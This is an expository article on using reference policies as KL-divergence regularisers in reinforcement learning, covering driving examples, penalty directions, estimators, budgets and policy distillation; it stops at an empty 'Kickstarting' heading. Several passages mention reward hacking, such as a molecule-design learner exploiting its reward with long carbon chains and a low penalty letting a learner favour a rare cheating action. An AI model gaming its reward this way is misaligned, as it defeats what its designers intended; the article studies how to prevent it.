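# Prior policies as regularisers in reinforcement learning, and whether they keep agents close to a trusted reference

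## Policies, rewards and reference policies

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to earn more. It can start from nothing, but often someone already has a way of acting that works and wants the program to start from it or stay close to it. Researchers call this a prior policy. When they add a term to the training that pulls the program towards the prior, the prior is a regulariser, the general machine learning term for something that steers a learner away from extreme solutions. Anchoring means keeping the program near such a policy throughout training.

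Suppose a company has a neural network that drives well in most traffic but occasionally crashes. Retraining it with a reward for not crashing may fix the crashes but make the rest of its driving worse. In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) addressed this problem by freezing the original network. They identified situations where it would eventually crash but the car could still return to safety, and trained a correction that applies only in those situations. Over 1,708 simulated city-driving scenarios, safety incidents fell by 48% and the system kept most of its driving performance.

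Most work on prior policies uses a less selective method, which lets the whole network change and penalises it for moving away from the original policy in every situation the car meets. Guan and Li object that these methods aim for safety and preservation everywhere at once, and neither guarantee safety nor stop the network from losing abilities it had. The question is whether a learner trained for reward, but kept close to a trusted policy, still behaves in the ways that earned the trust, and whether the answer depends on how engineers keep it close.

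### States, actions and values

A simplified version of a real experiment is enough to illustrate the definitions. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving*, put a simulated car behind two slow vehicles on a motorway. To get past them, the car has to slow down, fall back and change lanes through the gap behind, which lowers its reward at first but raises it later.

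In the toy version there is one *state* that matters (stuck behind slow traffic) and there are two *actions*, follow or drop back. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, here two steps long. Following earns 1 now and 1 at the next step. Dropping back earns 0 now and then 4, because the road is open. The *return* is the total reward over the episode, usually with each later reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. With γ = 1 the returns are 2 for following and 4 for dropping back. (With γ below one third, following would win, so the choice of discount can settle what counts as good driving.)

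A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Say the car follows with probability 0.9 and drops back with probability 0.1. Three quantities then describe how well it is doing:

- Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and keeping to the policy afterwards. Here Q is 2 for following and 4 for dropping back.
- V(s) is the expected return from state s when the policy picks the action: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2.
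- The *advantage*, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better an action is than the policy's average: −0.2 for following and +1.8 for dropping back.

All three depend on the policy. If the car always dropped back, V would be 4 and the advantage of dropping back would be zero, even though the road and the rewards were the same.

A *policy gradient* method improves the policy by making actions with positive advantage more likely and actions with negative advantage less likely. If θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers and J for its expected return, then in a one-decision problem like this one

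$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a|s)\, A(s,a)\right].$$

Let θ be the log-odds of dropping back. The gradient is then 0.18. For a car that drops back only 1% of the time it is about 0.02, and for one that drops back half the time it is 0.5. Dropping back is better by the same amount for all three cars, but the car that rarely does it learns very little from the gradient. This is the main reason to want a prior that already takes the better action some of the time.

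### How far apart two policies are

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a learner π and a reference policy π0, in one state,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_0(a|s)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the learner's policy from the reference policy is the average, over the learner's own actions, of the log ratio of the learner's probability for an action to the reference's. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero when the two policies are identical.

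Take the 0.9/0.1 car as the reference, and a learner that has come to drop back half the time. Then KL(π‖π0) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats. Swapping the two policies gives KL(π0‖π) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. The two directions disagree a little here, and a great deal once one of the policies almost rules an action out:

| Reference drops back | Learner drops back | KL(π‖π0) | KL(π0‖π) |
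|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 2.76 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.69 | 2.76 |

In the middle row, the learner often takes an action that the reference takes only 0.1% of the time. KL(π‖π0) is large and would grow without limit as that 0.1% approached zero, while KL(π0‖π) could never exceed ln 2, about 0.69. In the bottom row, the learner has given up an action that the reference takes half the time, and KL(π0‖π) now has no upper limit.

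A penalty on KL(π‖π0) may protect good conduct only weakly when the reference is inconsistent about it. If the reference always yields at junctions, a learner that stops yielding does something the reference never does, which increases the KL divergence in both directions. But if the reference yields half the time, a learner that never yields adds at most 0.69 nats per junction to KL(π‖π0), which a modest reward may well outweigh.

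Both directions of the KL divergence are in use, even for the same task. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, penalised KL(π‖π0) when training simulated drivers, while Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, used KL(π0‖π). *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports better results from KL(π‖π0) when training a small language model on mathematics, probably because the other direction kept the model's outputs more varied than the task rewarded. Most authors call KL(π‖π0) "reverse" and KL(π0‖π) "forward", but He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, call KL(π‖π0) "forward", so it is safer to check the formula than to rely on the name.

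When one distribution is fitted to another, reverse KL settles on one peak while forward KL spreads to cover them all. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this does not carry over to a learner that is also maximising reward. When the penalty is weak, both directions tend to favour a policy that concentrates its probability on a single high-reward region. The penalty's direction alone therefore does not determine which policy the learner reaches, though what the table shows about the size of each penalty still holds.

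### What serves as a reference, and whom people trust

The simplest reference policy is a hand-written controller. The lane-change rule of Zhang and colleagues picks exactly one of nine actions. Taken literally, it gives the other eight probability zero, so KL(π‖π0) becomes infinite if the learner gives any of them positive probability. Zhang and colleagues therefore assigned 0.9 to the rule's choice and split the remaining 0.1 evenly, giving each other action 0.0125. A learner that always agrees with the rule then has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.9), about 0.11 nats per decision, and one that always takes a particular other action has ln 80, about 4.4. Both values depend on the designers' choice of 0.9, which the rule does not determine. Because the 0.1 is split evenly, swerving into a barrier gets the same penalty as easing off the accelerator when neither is the rule's choice.

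Other reference policies are learned from data. Cornelisse and colleagues trained a network on 30 minutes of recorded human driving, froze it, and used it as the reference for a second network, which learned from scratch by self-play (driving among copies of itself). Chang and colleagues used a much larger model of human driving, which has access to the whole traffic scene, while each learner observes only its own surroundings. For language models, the reference is typically the same model after fine-tuning on good demonstrations but before reinforcement learning. The reference can also be an earlier snapshot of the learner.

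A reference policy can also contain no behaviour worth keeping. Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a uniform reference, which gives every action the same probability, turns the KL term into the familiar bonus for random actions. Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL*, learned the reference alongside the agent but withheld some information from the reference. In a walking task, the reference might receive information about the body but not the goal, so it learns how to walk but not where to go.

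The term "reference policy" describes a policy's role in training and does not imply endorsement. The *trusted policy*, written τ, is the one whose conduct people would vouch for. In the driving work, τ is the human drivers' policy and π0 is a network that imitates it; Chang and colleagues call their imitation network a "proxy". τ and π0 can be far apart. The learners in Cornelisse and colleagues drove substantially better than the network that anchored them, which nobody would have trusted to drive. A small KL(π‖π0) is evidence that π is close to τ only to the extent that π0 imitates τ well.

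### Faster learning and restraint

People add priors to reinforcement learning for two reasons. The first is to speed up learning, because the prior already tries useful actions and the learner finds the reward sooner. The second is to make the finished policy keep certain behaviours, whether or not they increase the reward. Tirumala and colleagues mention both reasons in one sentence, and the same formula can serve either, so the two are easy to confuse.

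Zhang and colleagues wanted speed, so they made the KL penalty strong early on and then relaxed it to let the learner outperform the controller guiding it. The learner's average reward was 44.9, against the controller's 24.7. This schedule doesn't guarantee how the finished policy will behave. The finished policy had no collisions, but the reward also penalised collisions heavily. With the KL penalty alone, the car never got past the slow vehicle, the same result as the standard algorithm without a guide. Success rose from 0% to 100% only when they also added 200 recorded episodes of the controller's driving, with a bonus on its actions, to the experiences the learner trained on.

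A prior can even slow learning. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes an experiment with reference policies whose average action achieved 60% of the best possible performance. The experimenters varied the spread of actions around that average. As the spread shrank towards zero, the KL term and the gradients exploded, and the returns fell or collapsed. The table shows the same effect on a smaller scale. When a reference is nearly certain, every departure from it incurs a very large penalty, including departures that would be improvements.

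Restraint looks different in the numbers. The reward in Cornelisse and colleagues was +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Among replayed human traffic, drivers without an anchor already completed 96.7% of their trips cleanly, and drivers anchored to 30 minutes of human data completed 96.8%. By that measure the anchor bought nothing. But collisions that were the learner's own fault fell from 2.1% to 0.7%, and anchored drivers took 64 time steps over a trip where the others rushed through in 38. They kept longer following distances and gave way at junctions, none of which the reward mentioned. (They also left the road a bit more often, 1.4% of the time against 0.6%.)

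An agent whose final policy is restrained may still act unsafely during training. It has to try things to improve, and a KL penalty acts on the policy's updates but does not block the action the car is about to take. For that reason, *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021), a robotics paper, says the penalty speeds up learning but gives only "limited safety guarantees" during training, and favours an approach in which the prior influences the robot's actions directly.

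### A fixed reference and a trust region

Reinforcement learning also commonly uses KL divergence to stabilise training, with a formula that looks similar to anchoring. Estimates of the policy gradient are noisy, and one oversized update can wreck a policy. *Trust-region* methods therefore limit how far each update may move the policy from the version just before it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind much of the work above, gets a similar effect by clipping the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one, so that the objective offers no further gain once the ratio leaves a narrow band around 1.

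Limiting how far each update moves a policy does not limit how far the policy moves in total. In the earlier example, the car drops back 10% of the time. If each update may change either action's probability by at most a fifth of its current value, seventeen updates can take that figure past 90%. No single update moves the policy more than 0.02 nats from its predecessor, yet the last policy is 1.8 nats from the first. As Tirumala and colleagues write, a trust region "does not necessarily constrain the final solution". Galashov and colleagues set a stricter test: a true trust region must leave the best solutions unchanged. A penalty towards a fixed reference generally fails that test, and it has to fail if it is meant for restraint, since its purpose is then to change where the learner ends up.

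Training a language model on human preferences often combines a KL penalty towards the starting model with clipping towards the current one. He and colleagues describe the penalty as a way to prevent reward hacking (earning the reward while getting worse at what the designers wanted), and the clipping as a way to keep updates stable. They argue that the two interfere with each other as the current model moves away from the starting one. They instead penalise divergence from both models, with a share α of the weight on the starting model and 1 − α on the current one. On a test of helpfulness, this raised the average reward from 9.07 to 9.52, and a judge model rated the resulting answers better than plain PPO's 58.5% of the time. However, once training settles and the current model stops moving, its term drops out, so the penalty pulls towards the starting model with only a fraction α of its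 nominal strength.

Other training runs replace the reference partway through. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long runs the KL term came to dominate and the policy nearly stopped changing, so the researchers periodically replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the learner. This keeps some of the stability but no longer ties the learner to the original policy. The measured divergence starts again from zero after each reset, however far the learner has moved from the original policy, so a low value late in such a run is not evidence that the original behaviour has survived.

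## Penalising divergence from the reference policy

The most common way to keep a learner near a reference policy is to subtract a penalty from its reward. For a single decision, with reward r(a) for action a, the learner maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0).$$

The prior weight β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence from the reference policy. If β is 0.2, moving one nat away from the reference improves the learner's objective only if it raises average reward by more than 0.2.

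### The best policy under the penalty

This problem has an exact solution. Define a candidate policy

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives r(a) = β log(π*(a)/π0(a)) + β log Z. Put that in place of r(a) in the objective and π0 cancels, leaving

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimum.

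In words, the best policy takes the reference's probabilities, multiplies each by exp(r/β), and rescales them to sum to one. For any two actions,

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\,e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

Two actions with the same reward therefore keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference policy. This is probably the penalty's greatest safety benefit. If a considerate and a rude way of overtaking earn the same reward, the optimal policy chooses between them in the same proportions as the reference policy, even though the reward doesn't account for manners.

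Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, tested this on a toy problem with 100 actions and two equally rewarded regions. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty reached both regions at every positive β they tried. A rival method, which trains a model to match its own behaviour after it has seen a correct answer, collapsed onto whichever region the starting policy slightly favoured.

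The protection weakens quickly as the gap between the rewards grows. A gap of β multiplies the ratio by 2.7, and a gap of 5β multiplies it by 148.

### A worked example with three actions

Suppose the reference takes action A with probability 0.90, B with probability 0.099 and C with probability 0.001, and the rewards are 0, 0.2 and 1. The formula treats C the same whether it is a brilliant move that the reference almost never makes or a way of cheating.

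| β | A | B | C | Average reward | KL(π*‖π0), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 14% | 0.7% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 20% | 11% | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| 0.15 | 44% | 18% | 38% | 0.42 | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 3% | 93% | 0.94 | 6.2 |

Halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 changes C from an occasional action to nearly the only one the learner takes. The odds of C against A are (0.001/0.90) × exp(1/β), so this halving multiplies them by e⁵, about 148. The divergence can't rise much beyond 6.2 nats, since a learner that always takes C is ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats from the reference. At β = 0.5 and β = 0.3 (where C is at 2.5%), the learner has barely moved from the reference, so an engineer who tried only those values would have little warning of what happens at 0.1.

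Only the ratio r/β appears in the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. If a value of β was safe with one reward function, you can't judge whether it will be safe with another without knowing how the two are scaled.

If the reference gives C a probability of exactly zero, the optimum never takes C at any β. Weakening the penalty then pushes the learner towards B, the best action the reference does take. But neural networks normally produce small probabilities rather than zeros, and these are often too large to keep the optimum from taking C. At β = 0.1, the optimum takes C less than 1% of the time only if the reference takes it less than about once in 1.3 million decisions, a rate too low for anyone to establish by watching the reference act.

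Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, shows that when β is large compared with the differences in reward, the optimum stays within a distance of order 1/β of the reference and, to a first approximation, does not depend on the direction of the KL divergence. In the example, penalising either KL(π‖π0) or KL(π0‖π) at β = 10 puts C at 0.11%. At β = 1, the first penalty puts C at 0.27% and the second puts it at 2.2%.

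### Decisions that follow one another

In a longer episode, the learner pays the penalty at every step, and an action now affects the penalties it will face later. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Matching*, set out the standard solution. Let Q*(s,a) be the reward for action a plus the best achievable total of later rewards minus later penalties, discounted as usual. Then

$$V^*(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_0(a|s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}, \qquad \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_0(a|s)} = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s).$$

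The right-hand side of the second equation is an advantage, called "soft" because the values include the penalties. So the optimal learner's log probability for each action equals the reference's log probability plus that action's soft advantage divided by β.

In the example of the car stuck behind slow traffic, following has a return of 2, dropping back has a return of 4, and the reference policy drops back 10% of the time. If the second step involves no choice and β = 1, then V* = ln(0.9e² + 0.1e⁴) ≈ 2.49, and the soft advantages are −0.49 for following and +1.51 for dropping back. The optimal policy drops back with probability 0.1 × e^1.51, or about 45%.

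As β grows, V* approaches the average of Q* over the reference's actions, and as β shrinks, it approaches the value of the best action. At intermediate values of β, the learner prefers situations in which the reference does well, because it can collect reward there without incurring a penalty for deviating. If the reference handles roundabouts well and junctions badly, a penalised learner has some reason to choose routes with roundabouts.

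Do and colleagues also prove a converse, that a policy is the optimum if its log ratios match its own soft advantages in every state. They use the mismatch as a training loss, which lets a language model learn from both stored examples and fresh attempts.

When reward arrives only at the end, such as a score for a finished answer, the penalties at each step add up to a penalty on the whole trajectory, and the optimum over finished outcomes is again π0 · exp(r/β). This result depends on setting up the reward correctly. In an earlier comparison, where a model was trained to reweight 25 clusters of points, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty appeared to miss some of the clusters. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) traced the failure to step rewards that did not sum to the score of the final outcome. With the rewards corrected and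 the algorithm adjusted to match the rival method's use of data, the learner recovered the target distribution.

### The reference as a Bayesian prior

Multiplying a starting distribution by a factor and rescaling is also how Bayes' rule works. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, take the resemblance literally. The reference π0 is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Training is then a form of variational inference, which means searching among the policies a network can represent for the one closest to the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof of the same equivalence for whole trajectories. (In a world with chance events there is a catch, since a posterior over trajectories would also favour good luck, which no policy can choose.)

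Korbak and colleagues give an example in which r is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the optimum is the distribution you would get by drawing texts from the original model and keeping each with probability equal to its chance of being inoffensive.

The same procedure works for the three actions. At β = 0.2, it draws actions from the reference and always keeps C, keeps B 1.8% of the time and keeps A 0.67% of the time. The kept actions have exactly the optimal proportions, and it takes 113 draws on average to get one. At β = 0.1, it takes about 930. The penalised learner only takes actions that the reference would take, but at a low β they may be actions the reference would take very rarely.

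Korbak and colleagues favour this view because it explains why the penalty belongs in the objective. Without the penalty, the best policy for a language model is to produce the single highest-scoring text every time, which they point out would be undesirable even with a perfect reward. The view also distinguishes choosing the wrong target distribution from failing to reach the right one. They admit that it offers little guidance on choosing β and does not explain an empirical pattern in which reward grows roughly with the square root of the divergence.

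Calling the reference policy a "prior" can mislead. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, someone who trusts the prior and reads the evidence correctly should trust the posterior. But a reward function is evidence only in the sense that designers chose to treat it that way. Halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 squares the evidence factor, which amounts to counting the same reward twice, including any errors in it.

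### How training code applies the penalty

A computer can calculate the divergence exactly when there are only three actions. A language model's actions are tokens (short pieces of text), which combine into too many possible answers for any computer to sum over. Training code therefore estimates the divergence from answers sampled from the learner.

The simplest estimator, K1, is log(π/π0) for the sampled action. Its average is correct, but individual values vary widely. At the β = 0.2 optimum in the example, K1 is −0.28 for A, 0.72 for B and 4.7 for C. More than two thirds of the samples are negative, although the true divergence is 0.49. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) reduced this noise with Rao–Blackwellisation, which replaces part of the sampling with exact averages, and found that it made training more stable.

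A popular alternative, K3, is π0/π − 1 − log(π0/π), which is never negative. Its values for the three actions are 0.04, 0.21 and 3.7, which also average 0.49.

Getting the divergence right does not ensure that the learner moves in the right direction. If k is either estimator, the gradient of its average has two parts:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[k(a)] = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\nabla k(a)] + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[k(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)].$$

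Changing the policy changes both the estimate for each action and how often the learner takes that action. Subtracting the penalty from the reward captures only the second effect, while adding it to the loss, which the software differentiates directly, captures only the first. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested all four combinations by training two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems.

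| Estimator | Placement | What it minimises on average, for one decision | Training in Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | KL(π‖π0), as intended | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Nothing | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | KL(π‖π0) − KL(π0‖π) | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | KL(π0‖π) | Stable |

Adding the K1 estimator to the loss has no effect on average and only adds noise, because the action probabilities always sum to one and the gradient contributions from different actions therefore cancel. Putting the K3 estimator in the reward is worse, since it rewards the learner for increasing KL(π0‖π).

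GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same question, puts K3 in the loss. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that K3 in the loss penalises the opposite direction of KL from the one its users usually write down, and they call this a bug. The optimal policy becomes βπ0/(λ − r), where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-action example at β = 0.2, this gives C a probability of about 80%, whereas the intended penalty would hold it at 11%. The reversed penalty penalises the learner for lowering the probabilities of A and B, but hardly at all for raising that of C.

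How much this matters depends on how far the model is from the reference policy. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics at β = 0.001, K3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave about the same reward for a given divergence. They suggest that the model had stayed so close to its starting point that the two gradients nearly agreed. When they trained the small model to match a distant 70-billion-parameter one, the correct gradient reduced the intended divergence, but K3 in the loss made little progress. They expected long training runs to reveal differences too, but did not test this.

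Shah and colleagues did find a difference in ordinary training. At β = 0.05, their 7-billion-parameter model scored about 6% higher (in relative terms) on mathematics with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss, and 19% higher on science questions it had not trained on. For the other model, the gains were 16% and 4%. These accuracy gains are a reason to prefer K1 in the reward for training, but they provide little evidence about which implementation better preserves the reference policy's behaviour.

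Long sequences add two complications. A penalty in the loss usually treats each token separately and leaves out the effect of leading the learner into contexts where it will diverge more. Tang and Munos found that accounting for this effect reduced the divergence faster. Large training systems also often learn from answers that a slightly older version of the model produced, which makes all four combinations biased. Shah and colleagues still found that the two stable combinations steadied such training when runs with no penalty broke down.

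A third estimator, K2, is half the square of log(π/π0). It is a biased estimate of the divergence, but when used as a loss term it gives the correct gradient for a single decision. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that K2 stayed smooth throughout training, while the exponential in K3 magnified instabilities when applied to whole sequences.

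### A price or a budget

Most of the experiments above fix β in advance. The alternative is to set a hard KL budget, which caps the divergence, and maximise reward within it. The best policy under a cap has the same form as with a fixed β, π0 · exp(r/β), with β chosen so that the divergence just meets the cap. In the example, a cap of 0.49 nats gives the same policy as β = 0.2.

A fixed penalty coefficient β and a fixed cap on divergence have different effects when the rewards change. If the designers double every reward, C rises from 11% to 93% with β fixed at 0.2, but stays at 11% under the 0.49-nat cap. If they instead divide every reward by ten, a learner with fixed β hardly moves from the reference, while the capped learner still diverges by the full 0.49 nats for a tenth of the gain. A cap therefore protects better against a reward that turns out larger than expected, while a fixed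 β is better at preventing changes that achieve very little.

An adaptive β falls between the two. Engineers choose a target divergence, and the training code raises β when the measured divergence is above the target and lowers β when it is below. This removes most of the dependence on reward scale. But the method controls the average divergence over many situations, responds with a delay, and relies on the noisy estimates just described.

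Divergence also adds up over an episode. A learner that diverges by 0.01 nats per step accumulates 10 nats in 1,000 steps, though at any given step it would seem to imitate the reference faithfully. A cap of 10 nats per episode would also allow the learner to copy the reference almost throughout and take C once with certainty, which uses 6.9 nats. Engineers who care about single disastrous actions therefore need to look at how the divergence is distributed as well as its total.

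### From KL control to learned priors

The penalised objective comes from KL control, a branch of control theory that dates from the 2000s. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied it to neural networks that generate sequences. They trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, kept a frozen copy as the reference, and rewarded a second copy for following rules of music theory. In the original network's melodies, 63% of notes were in excessively repeated runs. Reinforcement learning cut that share to almost zero, and listeners preferred the new melodies.

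Jaques and colleagues compared three algorithms and found early evidence that a learner can stay close to the original network on average and still lose one of its most reliable behaviours. One algorithm produced the melodies that were most probable under the original network, yet 29% of its notes were out of key, against 0.1% for the original and 1% or less for the other two. In a second experiment, on designing drug-like molecules, the learner exploited the reward, for example by producing long chains of carbon, and the researchers had to add further penalties to stop it.

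Later researchers trained the reference on the agent's own behaviour across many tasks. If such a reference receives all the information the agent does, the best reference is a copy of the agent, which makes the penalty zero. Galashov and colleagues avoided this by withholding information from the reference, such as the goal in the walking task. According to Tirumala and colleagues, the best reference in that case is a mixture of the policies for the different tasks, each weighted by how probable that task is given what has happened so far.

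For example, a robot might walk down a corridor and then turn left or right to reach its goal, with each goal equally likely. The mixture always walks forward in the corridor and turns each way half the time. The robot's penalty is therefore zero for walking and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats for turning the correct way, which equals the amount of information in the goal. Galashov and colleagues show that, in general, the expected penalty is an upper limit on how much the agent's actions reveal about the hidden information. The agent learns to use that information only where doing so increases reward by more than the penalty.

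The information hidden from the reference policy determines what carries over to new tasks. A reference that sees only past actions can pass on rhythm and smoothness, while one that sees the robot's body and nearby objects can pass on ways of handling them. The behaviour passed on is not necessarily good, because a reference learned alongside the agent has no particular conduct built in. If the agent drives rudely on every task, the reference will learn to drive rudely too.

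Withholding information from the reference policy can also make the penalty discourage good conduct. Suppose the reference has no information about traffic lights and stops at a fifth of junctions. A learner that stops at every red light is penalised ln 5 ≈ 1.6 nats each time, while one that ignores the lights and stops at random a fifth of the time is not penalised at all. If the penalty is meant to restrain the learner, the reference needs access to whatever information the trusted conduct depends on.

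## Copying a teacher: distillation and kickstarting

A divergence penalty starts from a reward and makes the learner pay for moving away from the reference policy. *Distillation* starts from the existing policy. It trains a student to match a teacher's action probabilities, and there may be no reward at all. The usual loss in a state s is the cross-entropy

$$H(\pi_T\,\Vert\,\pi) = -\sum_a \pi_T(a|s)\,\log\pi(a|s) = H(\pi_T) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\,\Vert\,\pi),$$

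where π_T is the teacher's policy, π is the student's, and H(π_T) is the teacher's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. The student can't change the teacher's entropy, so within one state a lower cross-entropy means a lower KL(π_T‖π). If the teacher is the car that drops back 10% of the time and the student drops back half the time, the cross-entropy is 0.693, made up of 0.325 for the teacher's entropy and 0.368 for the divergence.

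*Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) showed that methods called policy distillation can behave very differently depending on which policy generates the experience, the direction of the cross-entropy, and whether the student also learns from the environment's reward.

### Whose trajectories the student learns from

The simplest arrangement lets the teacher act and trains the student on the states the teacher visits, so the student gets no practice at recovering from its own errors. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give the standard worst case. If the student's error rate is ε on the teacher's states, its shortfall in performance relative to the teacher over T steps can grow as εT², because one early error can worsen every later step. The alternative is to let the student act and compare its choices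 with the teacher's in the states the student reaches. The shortfall then grows more slowly with T, provided that the teacher can recover from the student's errors.

Czarnecki and colleagues compared student-driven and teacher-driven distillation on 1,000 randomly generated grid worlds, each a 20 × 20 maze with rewards and penalties. Student-driven distillation reached the teacher's full score in about a third of the steps that teacher-driven distillation needed, and a tenth of the steps needed when random actions generated the experience. The advantage shrank as the teacher's behaviour became more random, presumably because a more random teacher visits more of the maze.

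Teacher-driven training did better on only one measure, agreement with the teacher along the teacher's own trajectories. That measure is less useful for anchoring, because a trained agent needs to resemble the trusted policy in the states its own choices lead to.

### Which direction to match

Swapping the two policies in the cross-entropy gives H(π‖π_T), the average of −log π_T over the student's actions. For the car above, −log π_T is 0.11 for following and 2.3 for dropping back, so a student minimising this loss always follows, even though the teacher sometimes drops back. Subtracting the student's entropy turns the loss into KL(π‖π_T), which is lowest when the student's policy matches the teacher's.

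The direction of the KL divergence then matters only if the student cannot copy the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, but the student can only choose one steering angle plus some noise. Minimising KL(π_T‖π) centres the student between the two routes, on the obstacle. Minimising KL(π‖π_T) usually settles on one side, which is safer here but loses half of the teacher's behaviour.

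There is also a practical difference. A student can learn from the teacher's whole distribution in each state, or only from the probability the teacher gives to the action the student happened to take. Czarnecki and colleagues padded their mazes with useless actions, from 4 actions up to about 4,000. Learning from the sampled action alone slowed drastically, while matching the whole distribution still worked well. (A language model chooses among far more than 4,000 tokens.)

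### An update that follows no objective

The usual update in student-driven distillation is mathematically flawed because it omits part of the gradient of the natural objective, the student's average total loss over its own trajectories. Like the gradient of the KL estimators above, this gradient has one part for the change in each trajectory's loss and another for the change in how often the student follows that trajectory. The usual update keeps only the first part. It improves the match with the teacher in the states the student visits, but doesn't account for how changing the student's actions also changes which states it visits.

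Czarnecki and colleagues proved that the truncated update is not, in general, the gradient of any function. If it were the gradient of some function f, the effect of parameter j on the update to parameter i would equal the effect of i on the update to j, since both would be the same second derivative of f. Dropping the second part breaks this symmetry.

This is often harmless. If the student has separate action probabilities for every state and never rules out an action, the update still converges to the teacher's policy. Problems arise when environment reward is added and the teacher can distinguish states that look the same to the student. Czarnecki and colleagues give an example that can be pictured as a drive through two junctions.

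The student turns right at the first junction with probability p. The second junction looks the same whichever way the student came, so the student turns left there with the same probability q in both cases. The returns are −1 for left then left, −2 for left then right, 0 for right then left and −3 for right then right. The teacher can tell which second junction it is at, and if it turned right at the first, it turns right again. After the student turns right at the first junction, the distillation loss at the second is 4q − 4, which is lowest when the student always turns right there (q = 0). There is no distillation loss after the student turns left at the first junction.

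With the reward gradient added, the usual distillation update raises p when q is above ½ and lowers it when q is below ½. It lowers q when p is above ½ and raises it when p is below ½. If the student mostly turns left at the second junction (high q), p rises. The student then incurs the teacher's loss more often, so q falls. Once q is low, turning right first no longer increases the reward, so p falls. This weakens the teacher's influence and lets the reward push q back up. The policy circles the point p = q = ½ forever, even with no noise in the gradients.

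Giving the student an extra reward at each step, equal to minus the distillation loss in the next state, restores the missing part and makes the update a true gradient. The student in the example then converges, but to turning right twice, which has the lowest return in the game. The loss is −4 when student and teacher agree, so the extra reward is a bonus of 4 for going to the junction where they agree. Adding 4 to the loss, so that agreement scores zero, doesn't change the uncorrected update, but it makes the corrected student avoid that junction and turn left twice.

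A corrected student is therefore trained to favour states where it matches the teacher well. Cross-entropy is never negative, so it discourages visits to states where the two disagree or where the teacher is undecided. Czarnecki and colleagues prefer a variant based on H(π‖π_T), which trains the student to make its whole trajectory probable under the teacher. This variant computes the current step's loss exactly and treats later steps' losses as negative rewards. They also suspect that researchers often hide the convergence problem by lowering the learning rate or stopping early.

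### Kickstarting

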